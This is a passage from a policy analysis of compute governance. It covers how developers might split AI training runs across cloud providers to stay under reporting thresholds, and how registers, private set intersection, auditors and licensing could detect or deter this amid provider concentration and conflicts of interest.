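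Now suppose that one customer rents this much from each of three unrelated providers.

| | One provider | Three providers together |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 758 | 2,274 |
| Aggregate TPP | 12 million | 36 million |
| Compute in a year at 40% utilisation | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 386 days | 129 days |

The combined total passes the threshold after a little over four months, but by then each provider has supplied only a third of it. The American rule doesn't add the providers' capacity together either if their data centres aren't linked.

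### Whether one run can span several providers

The customer might be using the three allotments to run three separate chatbots. To train one model on all of them, the customer has to get the chips to work together over long distances.

Large runs usually train several copies of the model at once and regularly combine what the copies have learned. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, one full set of changes is 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Meta's cluster could finish a training step in about six seconds, but sending 810 gigabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 65 seconds. An ordinary run over such a connection would therefore spend most of its time waiting, which is why developers prefer to put all the chips in one cluster.

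Communication between sites is now less of an obstacle to splitting a training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer algorithms that need far less communication, often as much as 500 times less. It also reports that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained across several data centres, though the distances between them are not public. In both cases one company coordinated the work, which is much easier than joining rented clusters at unrelated providers.

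Public experiments over ordinary internet connections have been much smaller. By mid-2025 the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models with about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, and these models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size. A model that small would need 167 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a more recent model with 72 billion parameters. A model of that size would still need about 23 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The paper recommends that authorities register clusters by their computing speed or memory.

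Kryś and colleagues conclude that splitting a run has become significantly more feasible, but they don't know how likely anyone is to try it. The leading developers have little reason to, since they gain more from very large clusters and everyone already knows that they train large models. A smaller developer planning a run just above the threshold seems more likely to try. Slow connections also don't prevent a developer from moving a run from one provider to the next, because all the chips in use at any moment are in the same place.

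### How banks deal with split deposits

American banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000. They must also add up the cash that one customer deposits in a business day, including deposits that others make on the customer's behalf, if the bank knows about them. Three deposits of $4,000 at three branches of a bank therefore require a report. If the customer goes to three different banks, none of them has to report anything.

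Splitting transactions to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money was honestly earned. A bank that suspects a customer of doing so must file a suspicious-activity report when the amount reaches $5,000, and it may not tell the customer. The Treasury collects these reports from all banks, so investigators can combine what different banks have noticed. Banks may also share information about suspected money laundering with each other and are protected from being sued for it.

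The system produces many false alarms. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, typically about 4% of the reports brought a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, and the 4% figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

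Financial-crime checks are also expensive. Compliance cost an estimated $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022, according to a figure cited in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 comment to the Commerce Department. They expect checks on compute to cost far less because so few customers come near the threshold. The example supports this. At $2 per chip-hour, each allotment of 758 H100s costs $13 million a year, and a provider with 100,000 H100s has room for at most 131 customers of that size, few enough for its staff to look at each one. Heim and Egan also observed in 2023 that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so the provider would probably notice a customer like this.

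Legislators could also copy the crime of splitting. It would be most useful where a duty depends on a single provider's count, such as an identity check that begins at a certain number of chip-hours. Without it, a customer who stays below that number at each of five providers breaks no rule. A prosecutor would have to prove that the customer split the work to stay below the threshold, since many companies rent from several providers to get a better price or to keep working when one has an outage.

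### What one provider can add up

#### Speed as well as total

Suppose a developer rents 3,300 H100s for 30 days from each of three providers in turn. Each provider supplies about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold, so none of them would have to report under a rule based only on total compute. If the rule also covered any customer with more than 1,000 H100s (about 10¹⁸ operations per second at peak speed), each provider would have to report on the first day of its rental.

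A rate threshold of 1,000 chips would miss the three allotments of 758. It would also trigger a report on a company that rented 1,000 H100s for a single day, which at 40% utilisation yields about 0.3% of 10²⁵ FLOP. The authority could reduce such reports by setting a minimum duration, but it would then learn about real training runs later.

#### Accounts with the same owner

A provider can combine the accounts of companies with the same owner. If three subsidiaries each rent 250 H100s, the provider treats them as one customer renting 750. Heim and Egan expected customers to have ownership details at hand, because new American rules would require companies to report them from January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider can't rely on American customers having filed this information.

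#### Linked data centres

The November 2026 rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't divide a customer's capacity among its own connected buildings. Applying the rule takes technical knowledge as well as legal advice. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that work may move between connected facilities and that intermediaries may obscure who ultimately receives the computing power.

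The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule counted by recipient instead. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), one of the rule's exceptions let a recipient get chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, in any number of shipments. That is about 1,700 H100s across all suppliers. Counting by recipient is better for detecting split runs because it tracks the customer, but no supplier knows from its own records what the others have delivered.

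### Pooling reports with the authority

Heim and Egan suggest that American providers report every six months how much compute they have contracted to each region of the world. This would take little work, since providers already have the figures, and would not reveal customers' identities. The reports are meant to show trends, such as a sudden rise in small rentals by Chinese companies. That might mean that some were splitting their work, or that they were moving small jobs abroad to free up chips at home for training.

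Such totals are unlikely to expose a single run. In a region where providers rent out 50,000 H100s, the three allotments make up 4.5% of the total, a share that ordinary growth could easily hide. The report may also come too late, since the combined run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 129 days.

With a central register, providers would report each large customer separately. Each entry might contain an identifier for the customer's ultimate owner, the number and type of chips, the dates and the chip-hours so far. The authority would add up all entries with the same owner. In the example, it would see 2,274 H100s under one owner after a month. It could then calculate that they might reach the threshold about 100 days later, which leaves enough time to ask the developer what it is doing.

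Providers all have to use the same identifier for a given customer. If one provider enters a subsidiary and another enters its parent, the register won't combine the two entries. Providers could adopt the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for companies that is already used in finance. The code doesn't reveal hidden owners, though, so the register would still depend on how well providers check who owns their customers.

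A register would also put every large customer's plans in one place. The authority could limit the damage from a leak by deleting old entries, but investigators may later need those entries.

#### When the reports should begin

Heim and Egan propose warning providers when a customer reaches levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. They also want providers to share information about customers close to the threshold, to catch split training runs. If sharing began only at these levels, it would come too late in the example, because each provider's own total reaches 50% of the European threshold after 193 days, more than two months after the combined run passes the full threshold.

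If a training run is split evenly, a warning at a fraction *f* of the threshold comes in time only if there are no more than 1/*f* providers. A warning at 50% is just in time for two providers, and one at 80% is too late even for two. At 10%, or 10²⁴ FLOP, each provider in the example would report after 39 days, when the combined total was still 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Setting the warning earlier also leads to more reports about ordinary companies.

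### Matching records without showing them

Providers compete, and each could use a shared list of customers to decide whom to approach with a better offer. Heim and Egan therefore warn of antitrust problems. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries two lists share without revealing the rest.

Replacing each company's name with a hash would not be enough. Few companies rent thousands of AI chips, so a provider could hash all the likely names and look for them in its rival's list. One common method uses secret numbers instead:

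1. Both providers turn each customer's identifier into a number in the same way. Suppose one customer becomes 5.
2. Each provider raises its numbers to a secret power. The provider with the secret power 2 gets 25, and the one with the secret power 3 gets 125.
3. They exchange the results, and each raises what it receives to its own power. 25³ and 125² are both 15,625, so the two providers can tell that they share a customer.

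If a customer is on only one list, their number has no match. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which makes it infeasible to recover the identifier.

Heim and Egan propose letting a provider learn only whether a customer near the threshold also uses a significant amount of compute elsewhere. Calculating an exact total takes a further step. For example, if three providers have supplied a customer with 4, 3 and 5 units of 10²⁴ FLOP, the first splits its 4 into three random pieces that add up to 4, such as 9, −6 and 1. It keeps one piece and gives one to each of the others, which do the same with their own figures. Each provider then adds up the three pieces it holds and publishes only the result. If the results are 11, 9 and −8, they add up to 12, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

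With only two providers, either could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. In that case, the total should go only to the authority, or the calculation should reveal only whether the total exceeds the threshold.

Private matching protects honest customers better than a register does, but it is more likely to miss a match when records contain mistakes. An official reading a register might notice that "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" have the same address, but the encrypted versions of those two names bear no resemblance to each other. The method also can't detect whether a provider left a customer off its list. The authority would still need to inspect some of the original records.

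### The choices compared

| Measure | Coverage | Burden | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate threshold at each provider | Large runs that move between providers; misses small simultaneous parts | Low, since bills show the chips rented | Authority learns who rents large clusters, even briefly |
| Adding up accounts with the same owner | Subsidiaries at one provider; hidden owners may escape | Moderate, because of ownership checks | Provider learns who owns its customers |
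| Counting linked data centres together | Capacity spread over connected sites; misses unrelated providers | Moderate for operators with many sites | Stays with the operator unless it needs a licence |
| Six-monthly regional totals | Broad trends only | Very low | No customer named |
| Central register | Runs split among all reporting providers | Moderate for providers; authority needs staff and secure systems | Authority sees every large customer |
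| Private matching | The same, if identifiers agree exactly | High at first, then low | Reveals only matches or totals |

A register seems the best place for a single country to start, because it needs no new cryptography and an official can correct bad entries. Private matching becomes more attractive when providers answer to governments that don't trust one another with customers' plans.

### From a shared customer to a single run

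A large combined total shows that a customer could have trained a reportable model. The authority still has to find out whether it did.

Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that split training runs can be detected efficiently under realistic assumptions about what providers can observe. Rahman and Tajdari say this requires every provider to reliably recognise training on its own chips, and warn that it fails if customers can disguise training as other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that classifiers become less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

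Suppose a disguise lets each provider recognise its part of a training run only 60% of the time, and the authority investigates when at least two of three providers report training. If the providers' errors were independent, the authority would investigate 65% of such runs. But a disguise that fools one provider would probably fool the others, so the real figure could be much lower. Adding up all of a customer's compute first, then using classification to clear honest customers, is therefore safer. The authority would have more companies to examine, but the total would include disguised runs.

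Network traffic can help connect the parts. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data a cluster exchanges with outside internet addresses, and which addresses those are. One provider may see only a steady flow to an unfamiliar address, while other providers' records could show that the address belongs to a cluster rented by the same owner. The authority should treat this as supporting evidence, because Kryś and colleagues think customers could probably mask such patterns, and honest companies also copy data between providers.

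When the evidence points to one run, the authority should question the developer, since no provider can explain what happened at the others. It could ask for the saved checkpoints from all three sites. If the clusters trained three separate models, their parameters should differ throughout, whereas copies of a single model would have been synchronized repeatedly.

The authority can't compel providers in other countries to report. Heim and Egan recommend an aligned scheme with countries that have many data centres, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, partly because customers might otherwise move to places with fewer rules. Incomplete coverage can still be useful. If only two of the three providers in the example report, the authority sees 1,516 H100s, whose combined compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 193 days. If only one reports, the customer appears to stay below the threshold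 all year.

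## How the number and ownership of providers affect reliability

Pooling reports works only if providers take part, and five firms are easier to bring in than a hundred. Heim and colleagues point out that one provider typically serves several AI developers, so an authority can reach all of them through a single firm. A concentrated cloud market should therefore help any scheme that relies on providers as gatekeepers, but only if developers have to go through them and the authority can act when one of them fails.

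### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It converts different chips into H100 equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

A company that owns chips doesn't necessarily control anyone else's access to compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has no cloud division, while Oracle mainly rents its AI chips out. Google uses some of its chips itself and rents others out. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and that half includes running Google's own Gemini models for business customers.

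Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it.

| Developer | H100 equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
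| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own company, now part of SpaceX |

The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, account for 48% of that. The other 52% belongs to developers that mostly use their own company's chips, so roughly half of this compute has no outside gatekeeper. The split is approximate, partly because Meta had begun renting from other clouds by then.

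These five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and many other users, and it is unclear how much of it was rented.

#### Shares of the rental market

Market-share figures usually measure sales. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, 2%.

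The three leaders' combined share of 61% is slightly below the 63% that Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) gives for the first quarter. Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, which here gives about 1,360. Under their 2023 guidelines, American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when this figure is above 1,800.

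But these sales include ordinary web hosting and storage. Only about a third of the market is specifically for AI, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Newer specialised clouds such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, had 5% of the whole market in the first quarter and a much larger share of its AI segments.

#### The count of over 100 providers

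In *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), Copenhagen Economics cited a 2024 industry survey as evidence of more than 100 providers of AI compute and concluded that competition was increasing. Amazon's cloud business commissioned the study and had an interest in that conclusion, because European and British authorities were worried about market concentration at the time. Copenhagen Economics acknowledges that it can't tell whether all these firms offer services that a buyer could substitute for one another.

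A footnote in the same study cites an estimate that the three largest providers may account for nearly 96% of new AI projects in public clouds. The two figures are compatible, since three firms out of a hundred can do most of the business. But a customer trying to avoid scrutiny would have reason to consider the smaller providers.

The number of providers that could host a training run depends on the run's size. A fairly small provider might have the 3,300 H100s needed to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 325,000. Few companies own that many chips, and fewer would rent them all to one customer. Control over access to compute is therefore much more concentrated for the largest runs than for runs near the European threshold.

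### The chance of finding one careless provider

Take a customer that every provider ought to refuse, such as a front for a company under sanctions, and give each provider a 95% chance of refusing it. If *n* providers decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Providers | Chance that at least one accepts | Refusal rate each would need to keep that chance at 14% |
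|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 98.5% |
| 38 | 86% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.85% |

To give the same protection as three providers, 38 providers (the number of sellers in the DNA test) would each have to be more than ten times as reliable. The DNA sellers were far less reliable than either case would require.

Supervision also gets harder as the number of providers grows. An authority with 20 inspectors could assign six or seven to each of three providers, enough to learn how each company's records and machines work. With 38 providers, each inspector would have to cover about two.

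The formula assumes, however, that the next provider doesn't know a customer has been refused. If providers shared their refusals and acted on them, the first refusal would end the search, and the customer's chance of being accepted would be 5% however many providers there were. The customer could try again under a new name, but inventing a company that could plausibly rent thousands of chips takes time and money. Sharing refusals could therefore provide much of the benefit of a concentrated market without the concentration. The law would have to let honest customers challenge refusals, because one provider's mistake would otherwise shut them out of the whole market.

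### When a large provider fails

Having only a few large providers can make a large gap in oversight more likely. If three equally large providers each have an independent 5% chance of failing to report properly, there is a 14% chance that at least a third of all capacity goes unsupervised. With 38 equal providers and the same failure rate, at least one failure is likely, but the chance of losing oversight of a third of the capacity is practically zero.

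Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly 5 million H100 equivalents. One percent of that, 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, could complete 15 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. An authority that checked 99% of a fleet this size could still miss more training than a small provider could do with all its chips.

Large providers are also better at security, which matters because the same clusters hold developers' models. Heim and colleagues note that one provider's spending on guards and cybersecurity can benefit several developers at once. But an intruder or dishonest manager at that provider could also affect all of them.

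#### Shared software and shared auditors

Providers are unlikely to fail independently, because they may buy the same screening software, hire the same auditors and rely on the same chip maker's measurements.

Shared weaknesses don't always help a forbidden customer. If three providers each have a 5% chance of missing such a customer, its chance of being accepted by at least one is 14% when their checks are independent but only 5% when they use identical software, because the second and third attempts add nothing. Shared weaknesses do harm when the authority relies on one provider to notice what another has missed. If a training run is split among three providers, each with a 95% chance of recognising its part, all three miss it once in 8,000 cases with independent checks and once in 20 with identical software.

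Reselling can produce a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. The neocloud's customer is Microsoft, so it may assume that Microsoft has checked the user, while Microsoft may not have the neocloud's detailed measurements. Each firm would then do only half of the checking, even though the authority would seem to have two firms doing it. A rule could make the firm that has the contract with the user responsible for identifying them, and the firm with the machines responsible for measuring the work.

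### Providers that own part of their customers

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its providers Amazon and Google owned 14.7% and 13.7% of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Both companies also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

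Anthropic has in turn committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The three companies also resell access to Anthropic's models, and those sales brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. In its filing, Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

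OpenAI's position is similar but less clear-cut. In October 2025, Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at about 27%, which later funding rounds have probably diluted. OpenAI has also signed cloud deals with Amazon and Google.

Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, which it runs on its own machines. OpenAI has no operational control over this compute, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Counting that compute might add around 25% to OpenAI's total. Unless the rules assign it to one of the two companies, each could honestly leave it out of its declaration.

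#### Whether they would collude

Heim and colleagues worry that a provider and a developer with such close ties would both gain from a false report. For example, Asianet Newsable calculates that Amazon gains about $1.9 billion on paper for each dollar that Anthropic's share price rises. If Amazon reported a serious violation by Anthropic and the shares fell 5% from the offer price, Amazon's stake would lose nearly $8 billion in value.

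Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has no board seat or observer there, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. This limits their control over Anthropic, but they still have an interest in its success, which is what matters for a gatekeeper.

A long contract gives a provider a reason not to cut off a customer. Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon runs to April 2036 and averages about $11 billion a year, or 6% of the current annual revenue of Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. A provider that cut off a customer because of a mistaken suspicion could perhaps be in breach. A law that expects providers to suspend access therefore has to protect them when they do so in good faith.

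There are also reasons to doubt that collusion would be common. OpenAI and Anthropic now rent from several competing companies. Anthropic rents an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from SpaceX, which trains rival models. SpaceX has little reason to hide Anthropic's violations, though it might have a reason to exaggerate them.

Investors can also create records useful to an authority. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion, in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching certain levels of computing capacity. If a developer reported a large capacity to its investor and a small one to the authority, an inspector could compare the two sets of figures.

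A provider that agrees to lie takes on legal risk and relies on others to keep quiet. It can more easily avoid looking closely, by choosing a less sensitive classifier or by accepting a weak explanation from a customer it partly owns. Lawmakers should be at least as concerned with this neglect as with agreements to lie, because it leaves no false document to find.

### What gatekeeper theory predicts

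The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the standard theory in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He argued that making third parties responsible for preventing misconduct is worthwhile under four conditions:

1. Penalties on the wrongdoers themselves don't deter serious misconduct well enough.
2. Private firms lack sufficient reason of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
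4. The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Cloud providers seem to meet the second condition, since a customer's undeclared training run costs them nothing and earns them rent. They probably meet the fourth too, because they already hold the bills and measurements and have few customers large enough to need checking. Whether they meet the first is harder to judge, because it depends on how likely an authority is to discover a violation without providers' records.

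The third condition is the least likely to hold. A customer can look for a careless provider, and a provider may prefer not to refuse a company it partly owns. A developer can also do without a provider by using its own data centres or building a cluster.

Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", which keep wrongdoers out, from "chaperones", which watch over a continuing relationship. A DNA seller is mainly a bouncer. A cloud provider can be both, since it decides whether to accept a customer and then hosts that customer's work for months. A chaperone learns more about the customer but depends more on them, and a long relationship gives the two time to develop shared interests.

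#### Auditors

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing the investigation into Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients, and the number of large international audit firms had fallen from five to four.

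When KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for $456 million and reforms. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three firms. An authority would face the same difficulty with Amazon, which has about a quarter of the cloud market. The authority could hardly shut the company's data centres without stopping the work of hospitals, banks and government offices.

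Enron was an extreme case, though, and large fees don't always corrupt an auditor. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied financially distressed companies and found no significant link between the fees an auditor earned for other work and its willingness to warn that the company might fail. Fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation may have kept most auditors honest. Cloud providers currently have less reason to fear either, since few outsiders would learn that a provider had missed a training run.

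#### Credit-rating agencies

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company issuing the debt usually chooses and pays the agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The other large agencies used similar assumptions about house prices and made similar mistakes, so investors learned very little by comparing ratings. Comparing cloud providers' declarations can have the same weakness when the providers share software.

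In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, the third large credit rating agency. As Fitch gained market share, the two established agencies gave more generous ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. A strict agency risked losing customers to a rival. Some DNA sellers gave a similar reason for not questioning orders. The credit rating case is probably the best historical evidence for having fewer gatekeepers.

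The record of rating agencies therefore supports both sides. Adding agencies made standards laxer, but when there were only three large agencies, they still all failed at the same time. In both cases, customers chose and paid the agency that was supposed to judge them, and changing the number of agencies didn't change that.

### Chip sellers as another gatekeeper

Chip sellers are one step earlier in the supply chain than cloud providers, and even fewer companies design advanced AI chips than rent them out. Sellers can also reach developers that own their data centres, such as Meta, which still has to buy Nvidia's chips. The November 2026 export rule already gives sellers part of this role.

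A second check at another layer makes forbidden customers less likely to get through because they have to pass both checks, whereas each extra provider gives them another chance to be accepted. If the second check is independent and catches half of the forbidden customers that a provider misses, each provider's effective failure rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. The chance that a forbidden customer gets through then falls from 14% to 7% with three providers, and from 86% to 62% with 38.

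But a chip seller learns less than a provider, because its checks end with the sale. It may not know who ends up owning the chips, since Nvidia often delivers to companies that assemble servers. The role would also have to cover companies such as Broadcom, which Epoch AI names as the vendor of the chips that Google designs for itself.

Chip sellers also have conflicts of interest. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI, so refusing to sell to one of them would be very expensive. Nvidia has also invested in some of its customers, including CoreWeave.

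Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard a seller's task can be. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no reason to think anyone had diverted the chips. Even if a seller can establish that all its chips are where they should be, it still doesn't know who is using them remotely.

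Lenders could also help an authority check what providers declare. CoreWeave has about $46.9 billion in debt, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). AI data centres often serve as security for loans, so a lender has its own reasons to check that the chips exist and that customers are paying for them. The lender wouldn't know what the chips compute, but an authority could compare its inventory with the provider's.

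### Which remedies suit which market

| Remedy | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors chosen and paid by the authority | Providers with stakes in their customers; in-house clusters | Few people have the necessary skills |
| Rotating the auditors | A few large providers that keep the same auditor for years | Each new auditor has to learn the site; little gained if all use the same method |
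| Separating cloud and AI businesses | A concentrated market with close ties | Very disruptive, and long contracts can recreate the shared interest |
| Liability for false or careless reports | Providers rich enough to pay | Encourages needless reports; a weak firm may go bankrupt |
| Licensing providers | Many small and medium-sized providers | Withdrawing a giant's licence isn't credible; newcomers face higher costs |
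| Second gatekeeper at another layer | Many providers, or developers that buy chips for themselves | Adds little if it relies on the first one's evidence |

#### A few large providers

When a few independent firms hold most of the capacity, the authority can get to know each of them well. American bank regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks, and a similar arrangement would be practical for five or ten cloud companies. The authority should also insist that checks don't all rely on the same software. It could run its own classifier on a sample of each provider's measurements, so that a disguised workload that gets past the industry's software might still be caught.

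Penalties must be ones the authority would actually use. It could bar a provider from taking new large AI customers, or delay its next delivery of chips, without disrupting existing users. Fines can also work if they are large enough. Amazon's revenue is running at roughly $800 billion a year, so a fine capped at 3% of revenue, like the European one for developers, could reach $24 billion. Amazon might lose $8 billion by reporting Anthropic, so a fine of that size would make staying silent unprofitable if the chance of discovery were better than one in three.

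#### Providers tied to developers

For providers with a stake in their customers, the choice of auditor matters more than the number of audits. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

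A data centre is much harder to measure than a chimney, but the same method would apply. Providers could pay a levy in proportion to their capacity, which the authority would use to hire and assign auditors. The authority could also rotate the auditors. The European Union generally makes large companies change their audit firm after ten years, which seems too long for an industry where chips are outdated after three or four.

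Fully separating cloud providers from AI developers would remove the conflict of interest more thoroughly. The United States moved toward this for auditors in 2002, when it banned them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. An equivalent law for cloud providers would forbid them to own shares in large AI customers, or make Google sell either DeepMind or its cloud business. Legislators are unlikely to do that just to improve compute declarations.

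#### Developers with their own data centres

If one company is both provider and developer, the authority could require it to keep separate accounts for the two businesses. Google's data-centre division, for example, would bill DeepMind as it would an outside customer, with the same records of chips and hours. The bills would give an outside auditor specific figures to check against meters and samples of the work, though they wouldn't be independent evidence. The auditor could also consult chip sellers' records, including Broadcom's for the chips Google designs.

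#### Many small providers

Licensing suits small providers because the authority can credibly threaten to withdraw a licence when customers can switch to another provider. The licensing requirement could start at around 1,000 H100s to exempt firms that have no bearing on large training runs. A firm just above that size would need most of a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

Fines do little to deter a provider that may fail anyway. CoreWeave, which is not a small provider, lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, and its shares fell about 42% in the month before it announced those results. A company in that position needs every customer it can get. An authority could require providers to post a bond to cover any penalties before they accept very large AI customers.

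Analysts at Synergy expect many of the newer clouds to struggle and the industry to consolidate. A scheme designed for dozens of providers may therefore cover far fewer, and some of those that remain may belong to the developers that now rent from them. Licences should lapse whenever a provider changes owner, so that the authority can reconsider which checks the provider needs.
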